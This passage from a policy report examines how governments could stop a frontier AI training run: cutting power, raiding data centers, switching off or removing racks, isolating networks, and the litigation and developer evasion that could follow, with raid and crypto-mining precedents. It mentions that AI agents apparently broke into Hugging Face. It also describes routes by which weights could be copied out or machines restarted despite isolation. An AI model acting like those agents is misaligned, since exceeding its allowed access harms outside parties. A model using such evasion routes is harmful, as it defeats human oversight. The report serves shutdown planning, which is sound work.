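Cutting power may harm a data center's other users more than its equipment. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three users of that site: Anthropic, the coding company Cursor, and SpaceX's own AI division. Cutting the site's power to stop one Anthropic model would also stop the other two users' work there. The US military could lose access to a system it uses. DiGangi's *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Defense Department called the site critical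 to national security in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI* reports that the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off the power endangered military operations. Officials trying to cut power to Colossus 2 could therefore face opposition from inside the government.

At an ordinary cloud data center, the other users could include hospitals or emergency services. The utility cannot tell who they are, because its only customer is the company that runs the building. The cloud company would have to identify these users and move their work elsewhere, which could take hours or longer if it had not prepared.

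Restoration can be quick if the servers never lost power. In July 2026 data centers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes. If the servers do lose power, technicians have to restore the electrical equipment, cooling, network and storage before restarting them, which would probably take several hours or days at a large site. NERC warns that how fast large loads reconnect matters as much as how fast power plants start up. At 50 megawatts a minute, one gigawatt could return to the grid in 20 minutes, so most of the delay would come from the work inside the data center.

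## Entering data centers, seizing servers and isolating networks

Officials can also send officers into the building. Police have raided data centers for years, mostly to collect evidence, and the largest case described here involved about 1,100 servers. A cluster of 100,000 current Nvidia chips has about 25,000 servers in 1,400 racks. Removing them all could take weeks, so officers would do better to secure the building, cut its outside connections and have technicians switch off the racks.

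### What officers would find on arrival

AI campuses are very large. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin covers 315 acres, and its three buildings total 1.2 million square feet. A site like this typically has a perimeter fence, a guarded vehicle gate, a lobby where guards check visitors, and separate data halls that staff enter with a badge and often a fingerprint or other biometric scan. Guards watch the cameras from a security room, and technicians monitor power and cooling from a control room.

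These people may work for several companies. A customer that buys Nvidia's standard cluster can place it in a commercial data center but remains responsible for running it, according to Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. The engineers who control the training job often work in another city and connect remotely, so there may be nobody in the building who can end it properly.

The hardware also differs from the servers police usually handle. Nvidia's (2025) user guide for its GB200 racks describes 18 trays per rack, each a separate computer with four AI chips, and nine more trays of switches that connect them. Pipes carry liquid coolant to the chips. Nvidia specifies that only qualified people should service the equipment, and it restricts access to service staff and users who know the hazards. Pressing a tray's power button leaves it on standby power, so someone with access to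 its management controller could probably turn it on again remotely.

### How earlier raids went

In 2009 the FBI's Dallas office was investigating complaints from AT&T and Verizon that companies had defrauded them of phone service. On March 12, agents took about 220 servers from Crydon Technology, along with routers, cabinets and power strips, as Zetter reported in *FBI Defends Disruptive Raids on Texas Data Centers* (2009). On April 2, they appear to have confiscated every server at a second company, Core IP Networks, according to Miller's *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* (2009). Crydon's owner claimed more than 300 customers and Core IP's owner claimed 50, Data Center Knowledge reported.

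The FBI seized all the servers and backup tapes of Liquid Motors, which managed inventory for car dealers and was not a target. The company asked a court to order their return, but the court refused after the lead agent explained that others might have used the equipment for fraud, according to Zetter's *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI* (2009). The investigation led a grand jury to indict 19 people, according to the Department of Justice (2010). But the seizures also put dozens of uninvolved companies out of business, at least for a time.

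A smaller seizure in Virginia shows how hard it is to pick out the right machine. At about 1:15 a.m. on June 21, 2011, FBI agents entered a data center where the hosting company DigitalOne rented space. DigitalOne said it had provided the information needed to find the server the FBI wanted. Its chief executive told The New York Times (2011, *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline*) that the agents took entire racks, perhaps because they thought each enclosure was a single server. DigitalOne had no staff on site, and the data center's operator told it about the raid three hours after it began.

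The company later reduced its estimate to one enclosure holding 16 servers, according to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011). Even so, the raid took the sites of more than 100 companies offline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011). One of them, the bookmarking service Pinboard, was offline for several hours and ran with reduced features for about four days, even though it had a complete copy of its data on another server and the FBI returned the seized server after about a day (Pinboard's *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid*, 2011).

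CyberBunker, a data center in Germany, hosted criminal websites in a former NATO bunker that its owner had chosen for its defenses. The building had iron doors and five underground floors. Police planned the entry for about five months. On September 26, 2019, more than 600 officers stormed the site and seized roughly 200 servers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Police raid NATO bunker data center*. They arrested the suspects elsewhere, some at a local restaurant, so none was inside to interfere. A regional police chief told DW that officers also had to crack the data center's digital protections.

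Raids in 2026 have involved similar numbers of machines. On October 13, Amsterdam police took one server that had belonged to an activist network and arranged to send a copy of its data to the United States (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Police quietly seize left-wing activist server for US government*). They planned to return the server afterwards (VPNLab, 2026, *Amsterdam police seize activist server at US request*). Later that month, Dutch police took dozens of servers from a data center in Limburg and obtained information on more than 3,000 customers of a hosting company used by criminals (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime*). In a coordinated action against an investment fraud network, police seized more than 100 servers and arrested seven people (Markovic, 2026, *Police seize over 100 servers linked to investment fraud*).

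The closest precedent in scale is Megaupload, a file-sharing company that leased 1,103 servers from Carpathia Hosting. Nearly 570 of them were in a building in Ashburn, Virginia, that belonged to a third company, Equinix. On January 19, 2012, US agents seized the Ashburn servers without moving them. They copied all the data on some servers and selected data on others, then gave up control after eight days. Canadian police removed servers in Toronto.

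Leaving the machines in place cost Carpathia Hosting about $9,000 a day, according to its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012). Carpathia could not log in to sort the files, and several parties wanted the data preserved or objected to handing it over. The servers were still in storage in 2015, at $5,760 a month, according to Data Center Knowledge's *QTS Wants to Wipe Kim Dotcom's Megaupload Servers Stored by Carpathia*. At the rental price used earlier for H100s, 100,000 idle chips would cost about $8 million a day.

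### From the gate to the control room

To stop a training run, officers would need more than a search warrant. They would also want an order telling the operator to disconnect and switch off named equipment. The US government's *Response of the United States to Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) states that the warrant required Carpathia to provide physical access, but that the government had to identify and collect the data itself. With only a warrant of that kind, officers could enter an AI site but might not be able to make anyone help them stop the run.

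Before arriving, officials enforcing the order would need floor plans, a list of the racks assigned to the developer and the name of a manager who can give instructions on site. They would serve the legal papers at the gate, and guards would normally let them in. If the guards refused, police could force the gate and doors, which would take longer but require no technical knowledge.

Officers would then clear the data halls and move everyone away from the computers, except the staff needed to run power and cooling. The operator would cancel badges and logins, as in a cloud suspension. Officers could occupy the building's control room without help, but they should not operate it. A mistake could stop the cooling while the chips were still running, or cut power to another customer.

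An engineer with the right credentials can run the cluster from a laptop, so taking the control room does not give officers control of the training run. They need an administrator, on site or on a supervised remote connection, to show them the scheduler's list of jobs and end the run. Without an administrator, they cannot save the run's latest state or tell which jobs belong to the model named in the order.

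Officers would also have trouble identifying the right racks. A hall may contain hundreds that look alike, and a label normally gives a rack's position rather than the model it is training. Without a list, officers would have to choose between shutting down the whole hall and risking a mistake like the one at DigitalOne. With cooperative staff and good plans, a team could probably secure a building within an hour of reaching the gate. If the run were spread over several sites, teams would need to arrive at all of them at the same time.

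### The work of removing 100,000 chips

A GB200 rack holds 72 chips and weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*. The number of racks is therefore

100,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 1,390,

and together they weigh about 1,900 tonnes. If each truck carried 14 racks, or about 19 tonnes, removing them would take about 100 truckloads.

Loading the equipment would take longer than driving it away. For each rack, a crew has to switch off the power, close and disconnect the coolant pipes, unplug the network cables and roll more than a tonne of equipment out of the hall. If each rack took four hours and 20 crews worked around the clock, they would need almost 12 days. Officials would also have to find 20 crews who knew how to do this, and a secure place to store equipment worth several billion dollars.

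Newer racks are heavier. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks were already running at four cloud companies in July 2026, according to Mitchell's *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (2026). Each weighs about 4,000 pounds, according to Hashrate Index's *Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*. The racks for 100,000 chips would therefore weigh about 2,500 tonnes, excluding those for storage, networking and ordinary processors. The full system that James describes in *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* has 40 racks for 1,152 chips, and only 16 of them hold the chips. At that ratio, a complete 100,000-chip cluster would have almost 3,500 racks, though some are for inference and a training site might not need them.

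Crews could leave the racks and take only the trays that hold the chips. Swapping a Vera Rubin tray takes about five minutes, according to Hashrate Index, so 20 crews could in theory pull 25,000 trays in a little over four days. But each GB200 tray also has about 15 terabytes of storage for temporary files, which can include checkpoints. That is enough for a full checkpoint of a trillion-weight model, although a tray would usually hold only a piece of one, so officials would have to guard every truck as if it carried the weights.

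Reinstalling and testing the equipment would probably take longer than removing it, so a seizure could easily outlast a 45-day provisional order. Removal makes more sense for a small hidden installation, since the four servers that can run a trillion-weight model would fit in a van.

### Switching the racks off in place

The fastest way to switch off a cluster in place is through its management network, which connects to a small controller in every tray. An administrator can use this network to turn off thousands of trays from one console, probably within minutes.

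If no administrator will help, technicians can go from rack to rack. Nvidia makes customers responsible for installing a clearly labeled main power disconnect for each rack. The disconnect also cuts the standby power that would let someone restart the trays remotely. At one minute per rack, ten people could switch off 1,390 racks in about two hours and 20 minutes. They should shut down the chips before the cooling, as in any planned power cut. Officers can then lock or seal the disconnects and post guards.

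Unplugging the cables between racks would end a large training run too, but each rack would still work as a separate 72-chip machine. A GB200 rack has about 13 terabytes of fast memory on its chips, more than enough to run a model with two terabytes of weights. An order against internal use of the model would therefore require switching off the racks.

| Action | Time for 100,000 chips | Help needed | Does a self-contained run stop? | Time to reverse |
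|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the racks | About 12 days with 20 crews | Specialists in power, cooling and heavy equipment | Yes, as crews disconnect the racks | Weeks or months |
| Switch them off and seal them | Minutes from a console, or two to three hours by hand | An administrator or technicians | Yes | Hours or days |
| Isolate the site's network | Minutes to hours | Network technicians or carriers | No | Minutes to hours |

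### Cutting the outside connections

Large data centers usually bring in optical fiber by at least two separate routes, so that an accident on one does not cut them off. The cables meet the building's own network in a secure room, where technicians with a list of circuits can unplug them in minutes. Telecommunications carriers can also disable a connection from their end, even if nobody inside will help.

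But a carrier may not know about every line. The developer or cloud company may own or lease private fiber between buildings or to distant sites, and multi-site training is likely to use it. Operators also often keep a backup connection, such as a cellular modem, for repairing equipment when the main network fails. Nvidia's guide lists seven separate networks for a GB200 installation. One links the cluster's main control computer to the company network or the internet, and another links to the controllers that switch equipment on and off. If the backup connection reaches the controller network, an off-site engineer could still restart machines after technicians unplugged all the main fiber.

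Satellite terminals are another possible gap in the network isolation, but at an upload speed of 40 megabits per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take more than four days. Officers searching the site would probably find the dish before then.

In June 2009, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered this kind of isolation in a case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against 3FN, a hosting company the FTC accused of serving criminals. The *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2009) required data centers to disconnect 3FN's machines from all networks immediately, without warning the company. They also had to secure the area and suspend 3FN's access credentials. The firms that connected 3FN to the internet had to suspend its network addresses, and law enforcement could enter the buildings to check that everyone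 had complied. Officials could adapt most of this for a stop order. The main advantage of the 3FN order over the Dallas raids is that the data centers' own operators did the technical work.

The order still hurt bystanders. Within two weeks, more than 20 outside parties had asked for access to their data, and one business claimed to be losing thousands of dollars a day. On June 15 the court appointed a receiver to give legitimate customers copies of their files, with $25,000 from the commission to start the work (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Appointing Temporary Receiver*, 2009). At a shared AI campus, if the operator could identify the developer's circuits, officials could avoid some of this harm by cutting only those.

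Complete isolation prevents anyone outside from controlling the cluster or copying weights over the network. Sites that were training a model together can no longer exchange updates. It also prevents AI agents inside from reaching other companies' systems, so it would be a sensible first response to an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face. Isolation takes little time and damages nothing, and it can protect the evidence while officers work out which racks to switch off.

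A training run can continue after its network is cut off if its data, storage and control software are all in the building. With automatic restarts, it might go on for weeks with little human help. If a run is spread across several sites using DiLoCo or a similar method, each isolated site could keep training its own copy of the model.

Cutting every connection could also lock out the engineers officials need. If a cooperative developer's staff work remotely, they should end the training job before the connections are cut, or keep one supervised connection. The building's alarms, telephones and links to the grid operator should stay connected, provided they have no path into the cluster.

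### Who could carry out an entry

In the United States, the Marshals Service enforces federal court orders and can call on other agencies. The US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Coreflood preliminary injunction* (2011), issued in the government's action against a network of hijacked computers, assigned enforcement to the marshals with help from the FBI. The FBI has specialists who seize computers and copy their data. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau also has enforcement agents, who could be useful because three of the four US proposals would give stop powers to officials in that department.

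These agencies know how to enter a building and preserve evidence, but handling an AI cluster also requires people who understand its cooling, power and control software. The Energy Department's national laboratories employ such people because they run some of the world's largest supercomputers, many of them liquid-cooled. Technicians from the companies that install AI racks would also be a good choice, because they know the equipment and most don't work for the developer.

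In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a tabletop exercise with AI companies on responding to a security incident involving an AI system. It was mainly about sharing information and coordinating a response, which is different from forcing a cluster to stop. To prepare for a forced stop, marshals, building staff and cluster engineers could walk through a working data hall together and time each step without switching anything off. They would find out whether the rack list was accurate, who could open each door and how many outside connections were missing from the operator's list.

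## Whether developers would comply, contest or evade

Nearly every method described so far works faster with the developer's help. A developer that receives a stop order could obey it, challenge it in court, or claim to have stopped while carrying on elsewhere. It could also do more than one of these, as Anthropic did in June by obeying the order and disputing it.

### The responses during a live run

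If the developer complies, its engineers carry out the orderly stop described earlier while storage staff freeze the weights. A developer that goes to court can stop first and sue afterwards, or keep training until a judge rules. A developer that stops first loses computing time, but it can resume from its checkpoint if it wins. If it keeps training, fines accumulate, its managers risk prosecution, and the model that worried officials keeps improving. A 100-day run would complete a tenth of its training during a ten-day court case.

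To evade the order and continue a large run, a developer would need a copy of the checkpoint, tens of thousands of chips that officials had overlooked, and silence from everyone who operates them, including any cloud provider's staff. Secretly using a finished model is much easier because it takes only four servers and a few people. Officials should worry more about hidden copies of the weights than about a hidden training run.

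A developer can also obey slowly or too literally. Its lawyers could ask which jobs count as training while its engineers keep the chips running until they get an answer. It could end the pretraining job and continue reinforcement learning from an earlier checkpoint. Or it could move the chips and staff to a model that the order doesn't name. The July FRONTIER text apparently does not cover a similar model that the company trains separately from scratch, so switching to one might be legal. The order would then achieve little if the danger lay in the training method.

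Officials can leave less room for this by listing the clusters and jobs that must stop and the deadline for each. They should also name a technical official who can settle questions within minutes, because an engineer who is confused by the order may behave much like one who is obstructing it.

### What idle chips cost

At the median H100 rental price used earlier, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a day costs

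100,000 × 24 × $3.38 ≈ $8.1 million.

Prices vary widely between providers. The table applies several of them to the same cluster and adds the fines in the two July bills.

| Basis | Per day | Over 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest marketplace listing, $1.49 per chip-hour | $3.6 million | $160 million |
| Median listing, $3.38 | $8.1 million | $365 million |
| Amazon, about $7.50 | $18 million | $810 million |
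| Most expensive large provider, $12.29 | $29 million | $1.3 billion |
| FRONTIER Act maximum fine, one violation | $10 million | $450 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act fine | $20 million | $900 million |

At the median price, the FRONTIER fine equals the rent on about 123,000 chips and the Kill Switch fine the rent on about 247,000. The 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations in the earlier example needs 290,000 H100s, which would rent for about $23.5 million a day. A company that considered only chip costs might therefore prefer to pay the FRONTIER fine and keep training. Real contracts can be larger still, and Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or about $100 million a day. The Kill Switch Act doesn't cover training, so its fine matters only for internal use and released models.

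These figures probably overstate what a developer would lose by obeying. The developer owes most of its rent whether or not it trains, and if the order forbids work on only one model, it can use the chips to serve customers or train something else. Switching off 100,000 H100s would also cut power use by about 140 megawatts, saving around $200,000 a day at $60 per megawatt-hour. Defying the order, meanwhile, could bring more than one FRONTIER fine if officials treated each cluster or model as a separate violation.

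The threat of prison is a stronger deterrent because a company cannot go to prison in place of its employees. The July FRONTIER text would extend criminal penalties to anyone who knows about an order and willfully breaks it or induces someone else to break it. An engineer whose manager asked them to restart the training run would therefore have a strong personal reason to refuse.

### What else would weigh on the decision

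A developer in a dispute with the government can lose much more than the fine. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, it canceled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from subcontracting to it. Anthropic told a court that the resulting cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Developers also depend on federal decisions about chip exports and power plants. SpaceX, for example, had the Justice Department's support in the lawsuit over its turbines.

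A developer that plans to list its shares has more to lose by defying an order. Anthropic filed confidential paperwork for a listing shortly before its June proposal on pausing AI, seeking a valuation of about $965 billion, according to *What's Happening Now*. A 1% fall in that valuation would be almost $10 billion, more than 20 times the FRONTIER fine for one violation over 45 days. If the company hid a breach of a federal order from investors, it could also face securities fraud charges. But investors might dislike a long halt just as much, so a listing would also give the company a reason to contest the order openly.

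Many of the employees who would have to help a developer evade an order are already uneasy. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, though he believes the company is trying its best. A developer could hardly count on such employees to keep a training run secret. However, staff might support open resistance if they thought an order was unfair. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting their competitor Anthropic in its lawsuits against the Pentagon.

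A developer's best reason to resist an order is that rivals may continue training. Anthropic wrote in June that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wanted. An order against a single company would have the same weakness. Officials could reduce it by sending the same order to every developer with a comparable run, but they would need evidence about each one. Foreign developers might still continue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

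A developer may also doubt the evidence. Anthropic warned on June 12 that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." A developer may also think the order is political, especially if it is already in court against the government. On June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Anthropic asked a judge to rule in its favor against the Pentagon without a trial. The timing doesn't establish the officials' motives, but it would make a company suspicious.

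A large US developer would most likely stop the run, criticize the order publicly and sue if the stop lasts. It would probably interpret the order narrowly and keep working on other models. Outright defiance becomes more likely if the order has no end date, applies to only one company and comes without evidence.

### What developers have said and done

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier," a summer 2026 employee letter on pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 withheld their names, according to a July 28 copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

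The letter is weak evidence that developers would obey an order, because it doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later. Anthropic had said in June that it would support a pause on the condition that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier" in several countries stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026).

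OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about how much power officials should have. On June 2, OpenAI published a plan that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that under this plan the center could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. On June 10, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. Blocking deployment would not by itself stop a training run, however.

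Alex Bores, a New York legislator, is skeptical of such proposals. In a post that Axios quoted, he wrote that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

OpenAI's actions this year are more informative. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused model training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). It also deactivated and encrypted an unreleased model involved in the attack and restricted researchers' access to it, which is close to what officials would want after a stop. In late September, the week before Florida asked a judge to restrict its work, OpenAI said it had paused training again, this time for its most capable models (Downing, 2026,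 *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). It said it would not resume until it had more safeguards.

OpenAI can therefore stop training when it wants to, and it survived doing so. But it chose the scope of both pauses, and the July pause did not prevent it from releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September or announcing days later that it had a more powerful model in reserve. OpenAI has also given way to officials, delaying the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and dividing access into tiers after the government found that the model had abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

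### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best guide to how long a court fight might take. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its limits on military use of its AI, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

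The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| Stage | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling on emergency relief | March 26, for Anthropic | April 8, for the government |
| Full ruling | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the government |
| Latest status | Government's appeal open in October | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13; case open in November |

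The judges in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, although they accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while it waited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They gave more weight to the military's choices during an active conflict than to one company's finances. A court asked to suspend a stop order might reason the same way, especially since a developer can resume a paused run from its checkpoint.

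The California judge was much less deferential. In her August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she described the government's record as "slim," found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and blocked the measures before her.

That victory did not cancel the designation at issue in Washington. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear that case. If officials based a stop order on two laws, the developer might likewise have to win twice before it could restart.

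### How a court challenge would change the timing

A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a government order, so the developer has to ask a judge for emergency relief. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day if the case seems urgent enough, but it normally lasts no more than a few weeks. A preliminary injunction can last until the full ruling, but it usually takes longer to get because both sides submit evidence first. In Anthropic's cases, the emergency rulings came 17 days after it sued in California and 28 days after it asked for relief in Washington. The full rulings took 171 and 200 days.

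*The Off Switch*, a post by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, describes the government's June order as having "no litigation window," and Anthropic complied before a court could realistically have heard a challenge. Court delays mostly hurt the developer if it has already stopped training, and the government if it hasn't.

The July FRONTIER text would delay a challenge further by barring courts from halting a provisional order before the Commerce Secretary issued a final one. Until then, the developer could only ask for a hearing before an officer chosen by the Secretary. If the Secretary issued a final order on day 45 and the developer sued that day, at the pace of Anthropic's cases it would get an emergency ruling between day 62 and day 73, and a full ruling between day 216 and day 245. The final order would expire on day 135 unless the Secretary renewed it. A developer could try to sue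 earlier by arguing that the bar on earlier challenges is unlawful, and officials could not be sure that every judge would refuse to hear the case.

The AI Kill Switch Act provides a faster appeal, but to the Secretary of Homeland Security rather than a judge. The Secretary must decide within five days of receiving it.

Conflicting rulings could make a run stop and start. In March the California judge delayed her own injunction for seven days so that the government could appeal, but in August she refused a similar delay. If a judge suspended a stop order with immediate effect, the developer could restart the run in minutes, and a higher court might stop it again an hour or a week later. Officials should ask for any such ruling to take effect after a short delay, so that the chips stay off while the appeals court considers the case. Weights and logs should stay frozen until the appeals are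 over.

Classified evidence would add to the delay. A judge can read secret intelligence in private, but the developer's lawyers may need security clearances to see it, which often take months. The government would have an advantage in the first days because the company could not answer evidence it had not seen. Developers could prepare by keeping a few lawyers and engineers with clearances available. Officials could help by putting as much of the technical case as possible into an unclassified summary, which would also help the developer fix the problem.

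### Lawsuits that ask for a halt

Private groups can also ask a court to order a stop. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Their complaint relies on California's unfair competition law and alleges that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. It calls five practices unlawful, including the recursive self-improvement of AI systems and the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

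An injunction against all five companies would partly address the complaint about rivals. It would be hard to carry out if it used the lawsuit's wording, because a scheduler's list of jobs does not show which ones amount to self-improvement. The judge would have to define the forbidden work by model, cluster or computing power.

A court order would probably come too late for an emergency. Florida's September request for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight was still pending in mid-November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking among other things to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

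Companies that slow down together face a legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A binding government order would give the companies a much better defense, which is one reason a developer might privately welcome it.

### Lavabit, Apple and Uber

Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas, showed in 2013 that a company can comply literally with an order and still delay its effect. The FBI wanted data about one user, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, and a court eventually ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the service's encryption keys. Levison delivered them as 11 pages of tiny print, which the government called illegible. The judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day. Levison supplied usable keys two days later, about 40 days after the first order, and then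 closed the service.

The fine worked quickly because Lavabit was tiny, and the same sum would be too small to pressure a frontier developer. The delaying tactic would be more useful to such a developer, which could hand officials millions of lines of scheduler records without explaining the project names, so an order should specify a usable format. Levison's decision to close the service also suggests that an owner may destroy something rather than surrender it, which strengthens the case for requiring developers to preserve model weights immediately.

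On February 16, 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, publishing its objections the same day and filing them in court nine days later. The FBI dropped the case on March 28, after someone else had unlocked the phone. Apple had not complied in the 41 days since the order, and it paid no fine.

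The FBI needed Apple's engineers to write new software, which gave Apple an advantage that an AI developer would lack. A cloud provider or utility can stop a training run without the developer's engineers. Delay would also be worse for the government in the AI case. The iPhone did not change during the 41-day dispute, but a 100-day training run would have completed 41% of its work in that time.

Uber came closest to evasion. Bloomberg reported in January 2018 that the company had used a system called Ripley at least two dozen times in 2015 and 2016 to lock or log off computers when authorities raided its foreign offices. When tax investigators arrived at the Montreal office with a warrant in May 2015, local managers alerted headquarters, and staff in San Francisco logged off every computer in the Montreal office. The investigators left without the records they wanted.

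AI engineers already control their clusters remotely, so they could lock officers out of the scheduler and the logs without building a special tool. This could prevent an orderly stop and hide evidence of what the run was for, but the chips would still stop once technicians opened the power disconnects. Uber's method is therefore a greater threat to an investigation than to the stop. Officers should take control of remote access as soon as they enter.

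### Moving abroad

A developer could try to continue the run in another country. It could send a full checkpoint over a fast link in hours, but it would need a large cluster already available there, since moving tens of thousands of chips would take weeks or months and require export licenses for many destinations. The July FRONTIER text also binds a developer's affiliates, and American executives who directed the work from abroad would still risk prosecution in the United States. Gradual relocation in response to a series of orders is more plausible, with developers placing their next large clusters in countries less likely to stop them.

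## What crackdowns on cryptocurrency mining show

There is no public record of a government forcing a developer to end a frontier training run, so the closest large-scale experience comes from Bitcoin mining. Miners race to guess a number that passes a mathematical test, and each winner receives new bitcoins. They run many chips designed only for this calculation, which use a lot of electricity, and they usually earn enough to have a reason to evade a ban. Outsiders can estimate the network's hashrate, the total number of guesses per second, from how hard the test is and how often somebody passes it. When a government closes mines on a large scale, the effect appears in public data within days.

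### China in 2021

A committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading in May 2021. By mid-June, Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan had announced bans or other restrictions. Miners in Sichuan thought they would escape the crackdown because they used hydropower (DSHR's Blog, 2021).

On Friday, June 18, Sichuan gave local governments until Sunday to close 26 companies that the State Grid, the main electricity supplier, had identified as likely miners, according to a translation of the order in CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown*. Power companies had to check their other customers and immediately disconnect any miners they found. Local officials had to search for more mines and report back within a week. Provincial planners monitored electricity use and reported on the shutdown every day.

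Officials could set a two-day deadline because they had already located these mines. Earlier in June, Sichuan's energy bureau had asked state power companies how many mines they supplied, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining*. The 26 companies were easy to list because they had registered with the government and set up in particular industrial zones. Smaller mines bought electricity privately from small power plants. The State Grid could not see these sales, and The Block expected the order to be less effective against the smaller mines.

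Fortune (2021) reported industry analysts' estimate that more than 70% of China's mining capacity went offline in one week of June. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down* gave a higher figure. Public data broadly support these accounts. The global hashrate reached its low on June 27, nine days after the Sichuan order, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). It fell 38% over June as a whole, according to Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021). China had about 46% of the world's mining in April. If it still had that share in early June, and miners elsewhere carried on as before, about five-sixths of Chinese capacity must have stopped.

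Detailed national rules came later, in a notice published on September 24 that forbade power companies to supply miners and banned new mines, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The notice also added 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour to the price existing mines paid while they closed. Sichuan added 2 yuan, although businesses there normally paid less than 1 yuan in total. Data center operators had to sign a promise not to mine.

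According to Forkast, national planners said in November that they would next target large clusters of mines and state-owned organizations that were mining. Parts of the Chinese state were apparently evading the national ban. CGTN (2021) reported that organizations caught mining on cheap residential electricity would have to pay punitive prices.

### Where the mining went

The table shows selected countries' shares of global mining. The figures up to January 2022 come from the Cambridge centre, including an earlier update, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). The last column comes from Hashrate Index, an industry data service, as reported in Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. A dash marks a missing figure.

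| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 14% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | — |
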